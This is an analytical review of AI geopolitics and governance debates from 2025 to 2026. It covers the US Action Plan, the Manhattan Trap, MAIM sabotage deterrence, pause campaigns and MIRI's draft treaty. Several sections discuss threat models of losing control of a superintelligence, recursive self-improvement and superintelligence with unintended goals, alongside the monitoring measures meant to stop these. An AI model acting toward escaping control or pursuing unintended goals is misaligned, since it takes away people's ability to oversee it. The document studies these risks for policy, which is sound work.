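The Paris AI Action Summit opened three weeks after R1's release. Vice President JD Vance told delegates on February 11 that he had come to discuss AI's opportunities, not its safety. He said nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He wanted American AI to be the world's standard and warned European governments that heavy regulation could kill the industry. He also warned them against deals with authoritarian governments, which could use their cheap technology to get into other countries' infrastructure.

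About 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed a statement calling for inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused for different reasons. Vance objected to international rules that would burden American companies, while Britain complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

By then Trump had revoked Biden's main order on AI and asked for a new plan. The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, with more than 90 proposals in three groups: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership abroad. It told agencies to remove regulations that slowed AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when deciding whether to fund AI projects there. It encouraged open models and called for faster permits for data centers and power plants. Under the plan,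 American companies would sell allies complete packages of chips, models and software.

The plan also addressed safety. It supported research on interpreting and controlling AI models, and called for the government to test frontier models for national security risks and for secure data centers for military use. It recommended closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment and exploring ways to check where advanced chips were. Strategists had asked for several of these measures.

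But while Aschenbrenner defined the winner as the country that controls superintelligence first, the plan said that whoever had "the largest AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. By that definition, attracting customers matters as much as research. The plan did not propose a government project to build AGI or a stage at which the United States would use its lead to slow down.

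Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based there. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China also published an action plan for global AI governance, which gave the United Nations a central role and called for common safety standards, shared infrastructure, open-source development and help for poorer countries.

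Li's language was far more cooperative than Vance's, but the Chinese plan included no limit on training powerful models and no inspections. The plan also suited China's interests, because a country short of advanced chips benefits from rules against technological exclusion, and the host of a new organization gains influence over it. Washington was offering AI to other countries through an alliance of customers, while Beijing was offering it through an organization open to everyone. A developing country might well prefer China's offer, but neither offer would have slowed a race to superintelligence.

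### *The Manhattan Trap* and the best reply

Katzke and Futerman wrote *The Manhattan Trap* within weeks of the Commission's report. They used the strategists' own assumptions to argue against a race, starting with the assumption that advanced AI would bring a decisive military advantage.

For the advantage to be decisive, capability has to rise suddenly. If it rose gradually, rivals would see what was coming and have time to catch up or interfere. But a sudden rise also makes an accident more likely, because it leaves engineers less time to develop ways of controlling the system. An accident would also be more damaging, because the system would be powerful enough to defeat any army.

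Secrecy creates another difficulty. A country needs it to stop foreign spies from stealing the work and erasing its lead, but rivals who can't keep up by spying may attack before it is too late. Aschenbrenner conceded much of this, writing that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous" and noting that 2027, his date for AGI, was also the year by which some analysts thought China would be ready to invade Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues likewise think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

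The last problem is that power could become concentrated inside the winning country. Aschenbrenner trusted the American constitution to restrain it. Katzke and Futerman answered that a weapon able to defeat every foreign army would also make a coup at home much easier. Aschenbrenner had a good argument that a government would be safer than an AI company's chief executive, but he had no good argument that a government with such power could still be restrained.

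#### When would a state hold back?

Katzke and Futerman admit that a government might race despite these dangers. In their example, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will. If it regards Chinese superintelligence as no better than human extinction, it will build, because 10% is less than 20%. If inspections reduced the chance of China building one to 5%, the United States would not build.

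They then describe the contest as a trust dilemma. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table seems to have the last two figures the wrong way round, which would make holding back best whatever the rival did.) If *p* is again the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is better when

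10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* > 1/9.

On these numbers, a state does better by cooperating if it is at least about 11% sure that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman chose the numbers as an illustration, but the example shows why imperfect inspections might be good enough. If peace is worth far more to a state than winning the race, it makes sense to accept some risk that its rival will cheat.

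Inspections also have to avoid revealing military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research suggesting that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology and the weapon is not spread throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but they argue that a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need enormous data centers that satellites could see and would not yet be part of ordinary life.

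This is the weakest part of their case. The companies closest to superintelligence sell their best models to the public, and the same data centers can train new models and serve customers. A satellite can photograph a data center but cannot show which of these its chips are doing. The paper also suggests whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips, which would help if governments accepted them. It acknowledges that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make inspection harder.

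#### The problem of breakout

Aschenbrenner had already given the best reply, that an agreement would be too easy to break. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of weapons. If one side cheated and built a few hundred more, the other could still retaliate. A world with no nuclear weapons would be much less stable, because the first country to build some would have an enormous advantage. He thought an agreement not to build superintelligence would be unstable for the same reason. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, the temptation to cheat would be overwhelming, and so would the fear that someone else was about to.

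The strength of this reply depends on whether inspectors can discover cheating, and other countries can respond, before the cheat succeeds. If a secret project needs two years and inspectors find it in six months, other countries have 18 months to respond. The same inspectors will be too late if a government can finish in three months by using its commercial data centers. Recursive self-improvement would shorten the time available, so an agreement should be easier to keep if it stops development well before that point.

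Katzke and Futerman can answer that a country that cheated might still lose control of its own system, and that a government which understood this would not be tempted. But a leader who was confident of controlling superintelligence would still be tempted. The breakout problem doesn't justify racing either. If superintelligence can arrive within months of a decision to build it, a rival that is losing the race has the same reason to strike at once. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, have since used a mathematical model to argue that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium.

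### Did policy follow the strategists?

The essays reached people near the new president. His daughter Ivanka Trump publicly recommended them in September 2024, and the Commission used Aschenbrenner's favorite comparison five months after he published. But American politicians had talked about an AI race with China since at least 2018, and keeping the largest possible lead in chips had been official policy since 2022. AI companies also wanted most of the Action Plan's domestic proposals, such as lighter regulation and faster permits, for commercial reasons, so these proposals are weak evidence that anyone in government had accepted the argument about superintelligence.

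Chip sales are a harder test of the strategists' influence, because following their advice would have cost an American company money. Aschenbrenner had called the export controls "incredibly prescient". If a lead of a few months might decide who controls the world, the United States should be very reluctant to sell its main rival equipment that the rival lacks.

In April 2025 the administration seemed to agree. It required a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion as a result. In July the administration changed its mind and told Nvidia it would grant the licenses. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump said approved Chinese customers could also buy the much stronger H200, with 25% going to the government.

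The processing power score from the 2022 rules shows how large this last step was. The H20 can perform about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 296 × 8 = 2,368, less than half the 2022 threshold of 4,800. The H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion, for a score of 15,832, more than three times the threshold and nearly seven times the H20's score. Even the H20 was more useful than its score suggests, because models that reason at length depend heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the H20 did this faster than some chips the rules banned.

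David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, defended the sales. He shared Nvidia's worry that Huawei would otherwise take its Chinese customers, and added that Huawei would use the revenue to improve its own chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. This reasoning makes sense if countries are competing over decades to build the largest ecosystem, but much less if superintelligence will arrive in two or three years.

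Trade also influenced the July decision. China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed, and Lutnick linked the decision to negotiations over them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied Trump in person. A government that believed Aschenbrenner might still have made some concessions for magnets, but it probably would not have given up part of a decisive lead for a share of Nvidia's revenue.

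Dubach counts these looser controls among Aschenbrenner's failed predictions and suggests that political coalitions are less predictable than computing trends. Another explanation is that Washington never adopted Aschenbrenner's beliefs. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman thought most American policymakers wanted to stay ahead of China in technology generally and had not decided to race to superintelligence. The chip sales suggest that this was still true a year later. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project, but it was meant to help government laboratories use AI for scientific research.

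Internal records of the chip decisions would be better evidence of the strategists' influence than speeches. If officials weighed the sales against an estimate of when AGI would arrive, the strategists had at least changed what officials considered. The strategists' contribution was mostly vocabulary if officials considered only Huawei, magnets and revenue.

China's response does not fit a race to superintelligence either. Soon after Washington allowed sales of the H20, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip, and officials discouraged companies from buying it. A government that expected the contest to end within three years would more likely have bought every chip it could get. Chinese officials may have been bargaining for something better, or protecting Huawei.

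## The proposal to deter a bid for AI dominance, 2025

Katzke and Futerman treated a losing state's temptation to attack as an argument against racing. Three months later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed using the same danger to keep the peace. They reasoned that a government may decide not to bid for dominance if it knows that its rivals would sabotage any attempt.

### Why rivals would not sit still

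Hendrycks and colleagues first argued against a Manhattan Project for AGI, which a congressional commission had recommended the previous November. In such a project, the United States would gather its best researchers and chips at a guarded site and race ahead. China would be at its mercy if the project succeeded, and might be destroyed along with everyone else if the United States lost control of the AI. Because China's survival would be at risk either way, they thought it would try to disable the project rather than wait for the outcome.

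Such a project would also be hard to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that frontier data centers cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily put underground.

A rival might tolerate being a few months behind while AI improves at an ordinary pace. The main worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* was an "intelligence recursion", its term for recursive self-improvement without people. Nobody knows whether a recursion would turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. But Hendrycks and Khoja argue that, because most frontier companies are planning for a recursion, governments cannot base their security on the hope that the lead would stay short.

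### A prediction and some advice

Mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, is both a prediction and a piece of advice. Hendrycks and colleagues thought it already described the position of the leading AI powers, because each could sabotage the other's projects fairly easily and would have good reason to. They also recommended ways to make that position less dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complained that the paper blurred the prediction and the advice. The difference matters because someone could accept the prediction and still think governments should try to escape the situation it describes.

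The responses form an escalation ladder. Spying is at the bottom, followed by secret sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centers. At the top are wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. A state that starts low gives its rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues said they were not advocating attacks, and they proposed several ways to keep a dispute from reaching the higher steps:

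- Governments tell each other which kinds of project they would consider intolerable, and keep talking as the technology changes.
- They learn to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary use, so that nobody attacks a data center that only runs consumer services.
- They build large data centers far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people.
- They avoid fortifying AI projects so heavily that only a military strike could stop them.
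- They agree to inspections, perhaps with help from AI, and to checks on where advanced chips are.

The advice against fortification is unusual, since a country that followed it would leave one of its most valuable projects open to attack. It also partly conflicts with the second part of the strategy, nonproliferation, which is meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips and protect trained models from thieves, and developers would build in safeguards against misuse. A company could perhaps keep out criminals without keeping out a superpower's intelligence agency, but that balance would be hard to achieve.

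The third part is competitiveness. States would still use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and the United States would make more of its own chips to depend less on Taiwan. MAIM therefore forbids very little of the competition already under way and aims to stop only bids for dominance that could leave every other country helpless.

### When would a state attack?

A small example with invented numbers shows how a government might decide. Suppose State B would lose 100 units if its rival, State A, gained sole control of superintelligence. Sabotage would cost B 20 units, including the retaliation it expects, and would cut A's chance of success by three-quarters. If that chance is *p*, B's expected losses are:

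- 100*p* if it waits
- 20 + 25*p* if it sabotages the project

Sabotage is better when 75*p* > 20, which means when *p* is above about 27%.

Suppose B finds a huge data center and cannot tell what it is for. An ordinary commercial project would have a 5% chance of giving A sole control of superintelligence, while a bid for dominance would have a 60% chance. B would leave the commercial project alone and sabotage the bid for dominance, but since it can't tell which it has found, it has to average the two chances.

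| B's estimate that this is a bid for dominance | A's overall chance of success | B's loss if it waits | B's loss if it sabotages | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.5% | 21.5 | 25.4 | Wait |
| 50% | 32.5% | 32.5 | 28.1 | Sabotage |

A new intelligence report could move B from the first row to the second even if nothing has changed inside the data center. If B's estimates are accurate, it ignores a real bid 30% of the time in the first row and attacks a harmless project half the time in the second.

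Inspections would help both sides. If they let B learn the truth before acting, its expected loss in the second row would fall from 28.1 to 20, and a harmless project would be safe. B could also wait for better intelligence. In this example, it should wait unless there is more than a 65% chance that it would learn the truth too late to stop a real bid.

Retaliation matters just as much. If A could credibly threaten to raise B's loss from carrying out sabotage from 20 to 80, MAIM would deter nobody. B would never attack, however certain it was, because sabotage can spare B a loss of at most 75.

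### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two work quite differently. Under MAD, the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that a nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What a state threatens | To devastate the attacker's country | To disable a rival's AI project |
| When it acts | After a nuclear attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
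| How visible the trigger is | Usually very visible | Possibly unclear even to the developers |
| Whether a strike achieves its aim | Almost certainly | Uncertain, and it may only delay the rival |

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters after the first Soviet atomic test. Even with this evidence, some senior American officials doubted that the US nuclear monopoly was over. Governments are unlikely to have an equally good way to detect superintelligence.

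Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work and find none of them clearly present in MAIM. For example, a country can usually tell who has launched missiles at it, but may not know who is behind a cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not require identifying the attacker, because a government that expects sabotage to ruin its project has less reason to start it. They say the nuclear comparison was only a teaching aid, and that MAIM is closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

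That answer meets some objections, but not the one that Mazarr, a RAND analyst, raises in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Mazarr argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first. MAIM gives both sides a standing reason to strike first. The comparison with Iran is not very reassuring either, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them.

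### Can a rival see the danger in time?

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that spies could miss important advances in AI. They can count chips and data centers, but a new algorithm may matter just as much and be harder to detect. DeepSeek's R1, for example, surprised senior American officials. Progress could also be too fast, or too spread out across laboratories, for intelligence agencies to follow. Spying could itself raise tensions, because it is hard to tell a spy who is monitoring a project from one who is stealing it.

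False alarms and missed threats are both dangerous. Arnold imagines the United States preparing to attack after seeing China stockpile advanced chips, when China only wants to offer a national cloud computing service. American spies might also overlook a powerful new design until it was too late.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes war more likely, but blame this on the race to superintelligence itself. Without MAIM, they say, governments would be just as frightened and would have fewer inspections and agreed procedures. This is a good defense of the inspections but a weaker one of the threats, because a government that has prepared an attack can act on a false alarm more quickly.

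In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis found a circular argument in how MAIM is supposed to lead to inspections. Governments would use the threat of sabotage to demand access, but they need access to know when sabotage is justified. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to start with ordinary spying, which is fairly easy because most laboratories have poor security, and to add inspections later. This can avoid the circularity, but only if laboratories do not become much more secure before inspections begin.

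### Where is the line?

Unlike a missile launch, AI progress happens in many small steps. If each new model does slightly more of the research than the last, a rival may never find a moment that seems to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. Hendrycks proposed a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, but such a line is hard to apply when automation is gradual. By late 2026, AI was already speeding up research at the leading companies, while people still directed much of it.

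MIRI objects that this red line is also very late, because if a recursion took only days or weeks, there might not be time to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If those projections prove too optimistic, they would use inspections to enforce an earlier line.

They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. However, a cyberattacker knows that it is attacking, while an AI company that trains a slightly better model may not think it is doing anything hostile. Vague warnings are therefore more likely to fail with AI, and governments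 would have to explain themselves much more often.

### Would sabotage work?

Destroying a data center does not destroy what the researchers know. Wildeford and Delaney note that a country could rebuild, move its training elsewhere, spread it over many sites or put it underground. Developers also save copies of a model as they train it, so MIRI expects most sabotage to delay a project rather than end it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have. In exercises that Abecassis had seen, players representing the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

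Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja report that Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, also saw a problem with the incentives. A state loses its project whether it stops work or is sabotaged, so a determined government might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

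Hendrycks and Khoja answer that dispersing and fortifying a project takes so much money and time that the state would fall behind. Chip supply chains are also fragile enough for a powerful state to block them for months or years. They add that MAIM is useful even if it only slows a bid for dominance and reveals a rival's intentions. This is plausible, but less than the original promise. A delay gives safety researchers more time, but it will not reassure a government that still expects a rival to dominate it a year later.

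Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. Advice to keep projects vulnerable is meant to prevent this, but a government that suspects its rival of cheating has a reason to ignore the advice.

### The risk of war

Chinese leaders might consider a cyberattack on an American AI project modest, but American leaders might see it very differently. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, under which the United States might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, in which case the United States would have no reason to believe their threats.

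If both sides did believe the threats, the result could be worse. In a 2025 commentary that Mazarr quotes, Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. They also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive".

Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses self-defense with aggression, because the state trying to dominate everyone else made the first hostile move. They accept that few people yet regard training an AI as hostile, but expect this to change once governments understand the stakes. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their distinction depends on both governments agreeing about what a project is for. If an American company thought it was building a better assistant, it and most of its customers would call an attack on its data center unprovoked.

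### Later revisions

Oscar Delaney later separated the prediction into three claims and gave each a probability. In Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the United States is ahead and China has to decide what to do:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months (60%).
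3. If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying these estimates together gives about 25%, but adding ten points to each raises the result to 39%. Delaney thinks the first claim could be wrong because many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. The second could be wrong if China expected to copy or steal American advances quickly enough to keep up.

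Delaney shows that whether MAIM would be good for the world depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a delay would help alignment, and how much worse a future dominated by the United States would be than one shared with China. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly impossible without a long delay might accept a real risk of war to get one.

RAND analysts have since proposed nearly the opposite of MAIM's advice on vulnerability. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also disperse and defend its AI infrastructure, avoid falling far behind, and prepare society for attacks and accidents. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also propose making the AI industry more resilient and improving defenses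 against AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it.

Mazarr's plan suits the world he expects, in which superintelligence arrives in many small steps and at different times in different fields. No single advance would then give one country control over the others, so countries would have little reason to attack. If a recursion produced a sudden jump, a promise not to attack would be much harder to keep. A state that had dispersed and fortified its projects would also be harder to stop.

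MIRI would change MAIM in the other direction, by drawing the red line well before advanced AI exists. Governments might restrict the making of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers, which are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. This would make cheating easier to catch in time but would also delay some of AI's benefits. MIRI's version is closer to a halt enforced by governments than to a standoff between rivals who keep building.

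### Competition without a winner

MAIM is meant to prevent dominance without relying on trust, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side of the debate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not count it as racing, because it would slow both rivals down. Hendrycks and Khoja think it could lead to cooperation, because a government is more likely to accept limits if it can detect and stop violations.

Supporters of dominance have a reason to reject MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States fortifies its AI projects, hides its progress and threatens massive retaliation for any attack. This would preserve the possibility of a decisive American victory, which could be used to make the world more democratic. They call the strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

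Two of the three people who proposed MAIM had supported competition with China. Schmidt had done so as chairman of the national commission on AI. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper ad telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. In March they still wanted the United States to compete hard in chips, weapons and the economy, and objected only to a bid for a monopoly on superintelligence.

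So far there is little public sign that the American and Chinese governments see things as MAIM predicts. Mazarr finds that American officials assume they can stay ahead, while most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest and do not see a decisive defeat approaching. These views could change quickly if one side began a recursion. The lack of public signs is also weak evidence about the lower steps of the ladder, since governments rarely announce spying or secret sabotage.

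## Campaigns to halt superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected rivals to keep building AI under the threat of sabotage, while other people campaigned for a halt. Most of these campaigners did not run AI companies, and between 2023 and 2025 their main demand grew from a six-month pause to a prohibition with no end date.

### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated eight days after the release of GPT-4, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The open letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every key developer. It also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared rules that made AI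 systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Companies could continue other research and keep selling their existing products.

The letter has almost 32,000 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. The Decoder also noticed three DeepMind researchers among the signatories. OpenAI had recently written that developers might at some point need to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. The signatories quoted this and replied, "That point is now."

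The threshold was hard to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), published a few days later, describes the pause as covering models "larger than GPT-4". Size is a different test from power, because better algorithms can make a smaller model more powerful. OpenAI had also not disclosed GPT-4's size. The pause would have disadvantaged OpenAI most, since it was in the lead and would have had to stop advancing while its competitors trained models up to GPT-4's level.

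No pause followed. The leaders of the main companies did not sign, nobody had a way to check whether a laboratory had stopped, and six months was too short for most governments to pass a law. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not describe this as a pause.

### From a pause to a prohibition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He called instead for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that superintelligence would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods and understanding.

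Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on how developers make AI. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until a model behaves well in training. Nobody writes the model's goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behavior. They therefore expect a superintelligence to end up with goals that its makers did not intend and that leave no room for people. They argue that it would be capable enough to achieve those goals, and that its makers would have no chance to learn from the mistake.

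The most disputed claim is that imprecise training would lead to extinction. Current models mostly do roughly what people ask. This may mean that imprecise training is good enough, or that the models are still too weak for their hidden faults to matter much. But the case for a halt does not require the book's near-certainty about extinction. Many experts put the risk at around 10%, and MIRI's researchers argue that even this would be far too high.

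The same month, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 public figures asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. Every country would ban certain things, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons or letting it copy itself without permission. This is a more modest request than a halt, because a company could keep training more capable models as long as it stayed within the lines. Governments had announced no such agreement by early December 2026.

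The Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on October 22, 2025. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep control of it, and the public strongly supports it. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was not a temporary pause like the one proposed in a 2023 open letter. That letter would have stopped the next generation of models, whereas the statement concerned only superintelligence and did not say how close to it a company could get.

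Neither condition has a defined test. Scientists would have to decide how many dissenters a consensus allows, and a Chinese government might not accept a vote of Americans as public buy-in. This vagueness probably helped attract such different signatories. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The AI Track's *Leading AI, Business, and Media Figures Call for Superintelligence Ban* adds several AI researchers based in China, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The number of signatories later passed 134,000.

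The institute published a poll with the statement. According to a comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), an online forum post, 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development. The result shows that the campaigners' position was not fringe. It doesn't show how much people would give up for a halt, or whether they would still want one if China refused to join.

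### MIRI's draft treaty

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a prohibition for MIRI with rules that inspectors could apply, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country, and the halt could last for decades.

The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do.

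| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, to retrain a model that already exists | Banned |

These limits are low. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the maximum. Between 50 and 100 models were already over the limit in mid-2025, and people could keep using them.

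To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. Scher and colleagues chose this size to match the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic speed take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could run small experiments, but training a banned model would take years.

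Better algorithms would soon undermine this calculation. If they keep cutting the operations needed for training to about a third each year, after four years a model that once needed 10²⁴ operations will need about 1.2 × 10²², which the same 16 chips could perform in nine days. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, could continue.

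Countries that suspected cheating could ask for an inspection at 24 hours' notice, up to 20 times a year in any one country. Penalties would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could use cyberattacks or military force to destroy the equipment, including in a country that had never joined.

#### What it would take to check

| Task | What governments can do now | What they would still need |
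|---|---|---|
| Find data centers | Probably locate those with 10,000 or more advanced chips | Sales records, interviews and police investigations to find small clusters |
| Track new chips | Watch the few companies that make nearly all of them | Inspectors in factories, and power to stop production where tracking fails |
| Check what chips are doing | Put inspectors and cameras on site | Access to code and training data; secure remote checks, which may take two to five years to develop |
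| Enforce the research ban | Identify the roughly 5,000 researchers at leading companies | Interviews, monitoring of researchers' jobs, auditors inside companies |
| Stop existing models from doing AI research | Use the kind of screening that companies already do for misuse | Monitoring methods that may not be possible |

The last row has become much more important since the draft appeared. In 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that existing models did not obviously seem capable of greatly speeding up work on superintelligence. By late 2026 AI was already speeding up research at leading companies. A halt that began now would have to control how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones, and Scher and colleagues had warned that this would be harder and more invasive.

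The draft treaty would require chips to stay off until inspectors could adequately monitor them. This is the simplest way to deal with gaps in monitoring technology, and it would make the treaty workable sooner. But governments would find the treaty much harder to accept if it shut down services that millions of people use.

### Objections to a halt

Many critics expect a halt to reward whoever cheats. Aschenbrenner's breakout problem is especially serious for this draft because the chips would keep running, so a country that expelled the inspectors could start a banned training run almost at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that a breakout might take a decade or more if governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. Their draft keeps the chips so that people can still use today's AI, and it relies on inspections and the threat of force to deter cheating.

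Another weakness is that each inspection needs the agreement of an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. Both would continue to spy on each other, and a veto would look very suspicious, but a government deciding whether to attack would find suspicion less useful than proof.

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China might gain a couple of years if they did not enforce it on other countries. MIRI concludes that everyone must join, but supporters of dominance can accept the same figures and conclude that restraint is pointless unless everyone does.

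Another objection is that the extra time would be wasted because safety researchers need more capable models to study. Scher and colleagues reply that researchers have not solved easier problems in the models they already have, such as stopping users from tricking them into breaking their rules. Waiting until models are more useful for research is also risky because nobody can tell which model will be the first dangerous one. Some companies hope that AI will do much of the alignment research itself, but Scher and colleagues answer that any AI able to solve the problem might be too dangerous to trust with it.

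These are good reasons not to rush, but they do not fully answer the objection. Scher and colleagues expect far harder alignment problems to appear only in very advanced systems. Yet one of their suggested conditions for ending the halt is that researchers have a multi-year record of solving alignment problems. Success with weaker models might not show that the same methods would work on stronger ones. The draft allows exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, and its suggested conditions include a single, globally monitored project that would proceed cautiously. Researchers might have to use that project to study the hardest problems, which would mean accepting some of the risk the halt was meant to avoid.

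The halt could also concentrate power. Two governments would control the executive council, and every member state would have to monitor researchers and restrict what they publish. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse this authority, and suggest narrow legal powers and openness as safeguards. They argue that racing to build superintelligence is worse, because between one and ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. This argument is most persuasive to readers who think alignment is achievable. If nobody can align a superintelligence, as MIRI fears, nobody will control it, and the danger of state surveillance has to be weighed against the danger of extinction instead.

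Finally, enforcement could cause a war. Under MAIM, a government has to guess whether a rival's project is a bid for dominance. MIRI's draft draws a clearer line by treating any unauthorized training run over the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence. Developers would know when they were crossing it, which should prevent some misunderstandings. But the same rule could give a government a legal pretext to bomb a company that had only trained a better chatbot. The draft requires force to be necessary and proportionate, and forbids using it to seize territory or change a regime. Those limits would offer little reassurance to a nuclear power that had never signed. Whether the risk is worth taking depends mostly on how likely extinction would be without a halt.

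Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for any of this. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as support grows.

### The lawsuit of November 2026

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying more capable AI systems, and to stop AI systems from researching such systems autonomously, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

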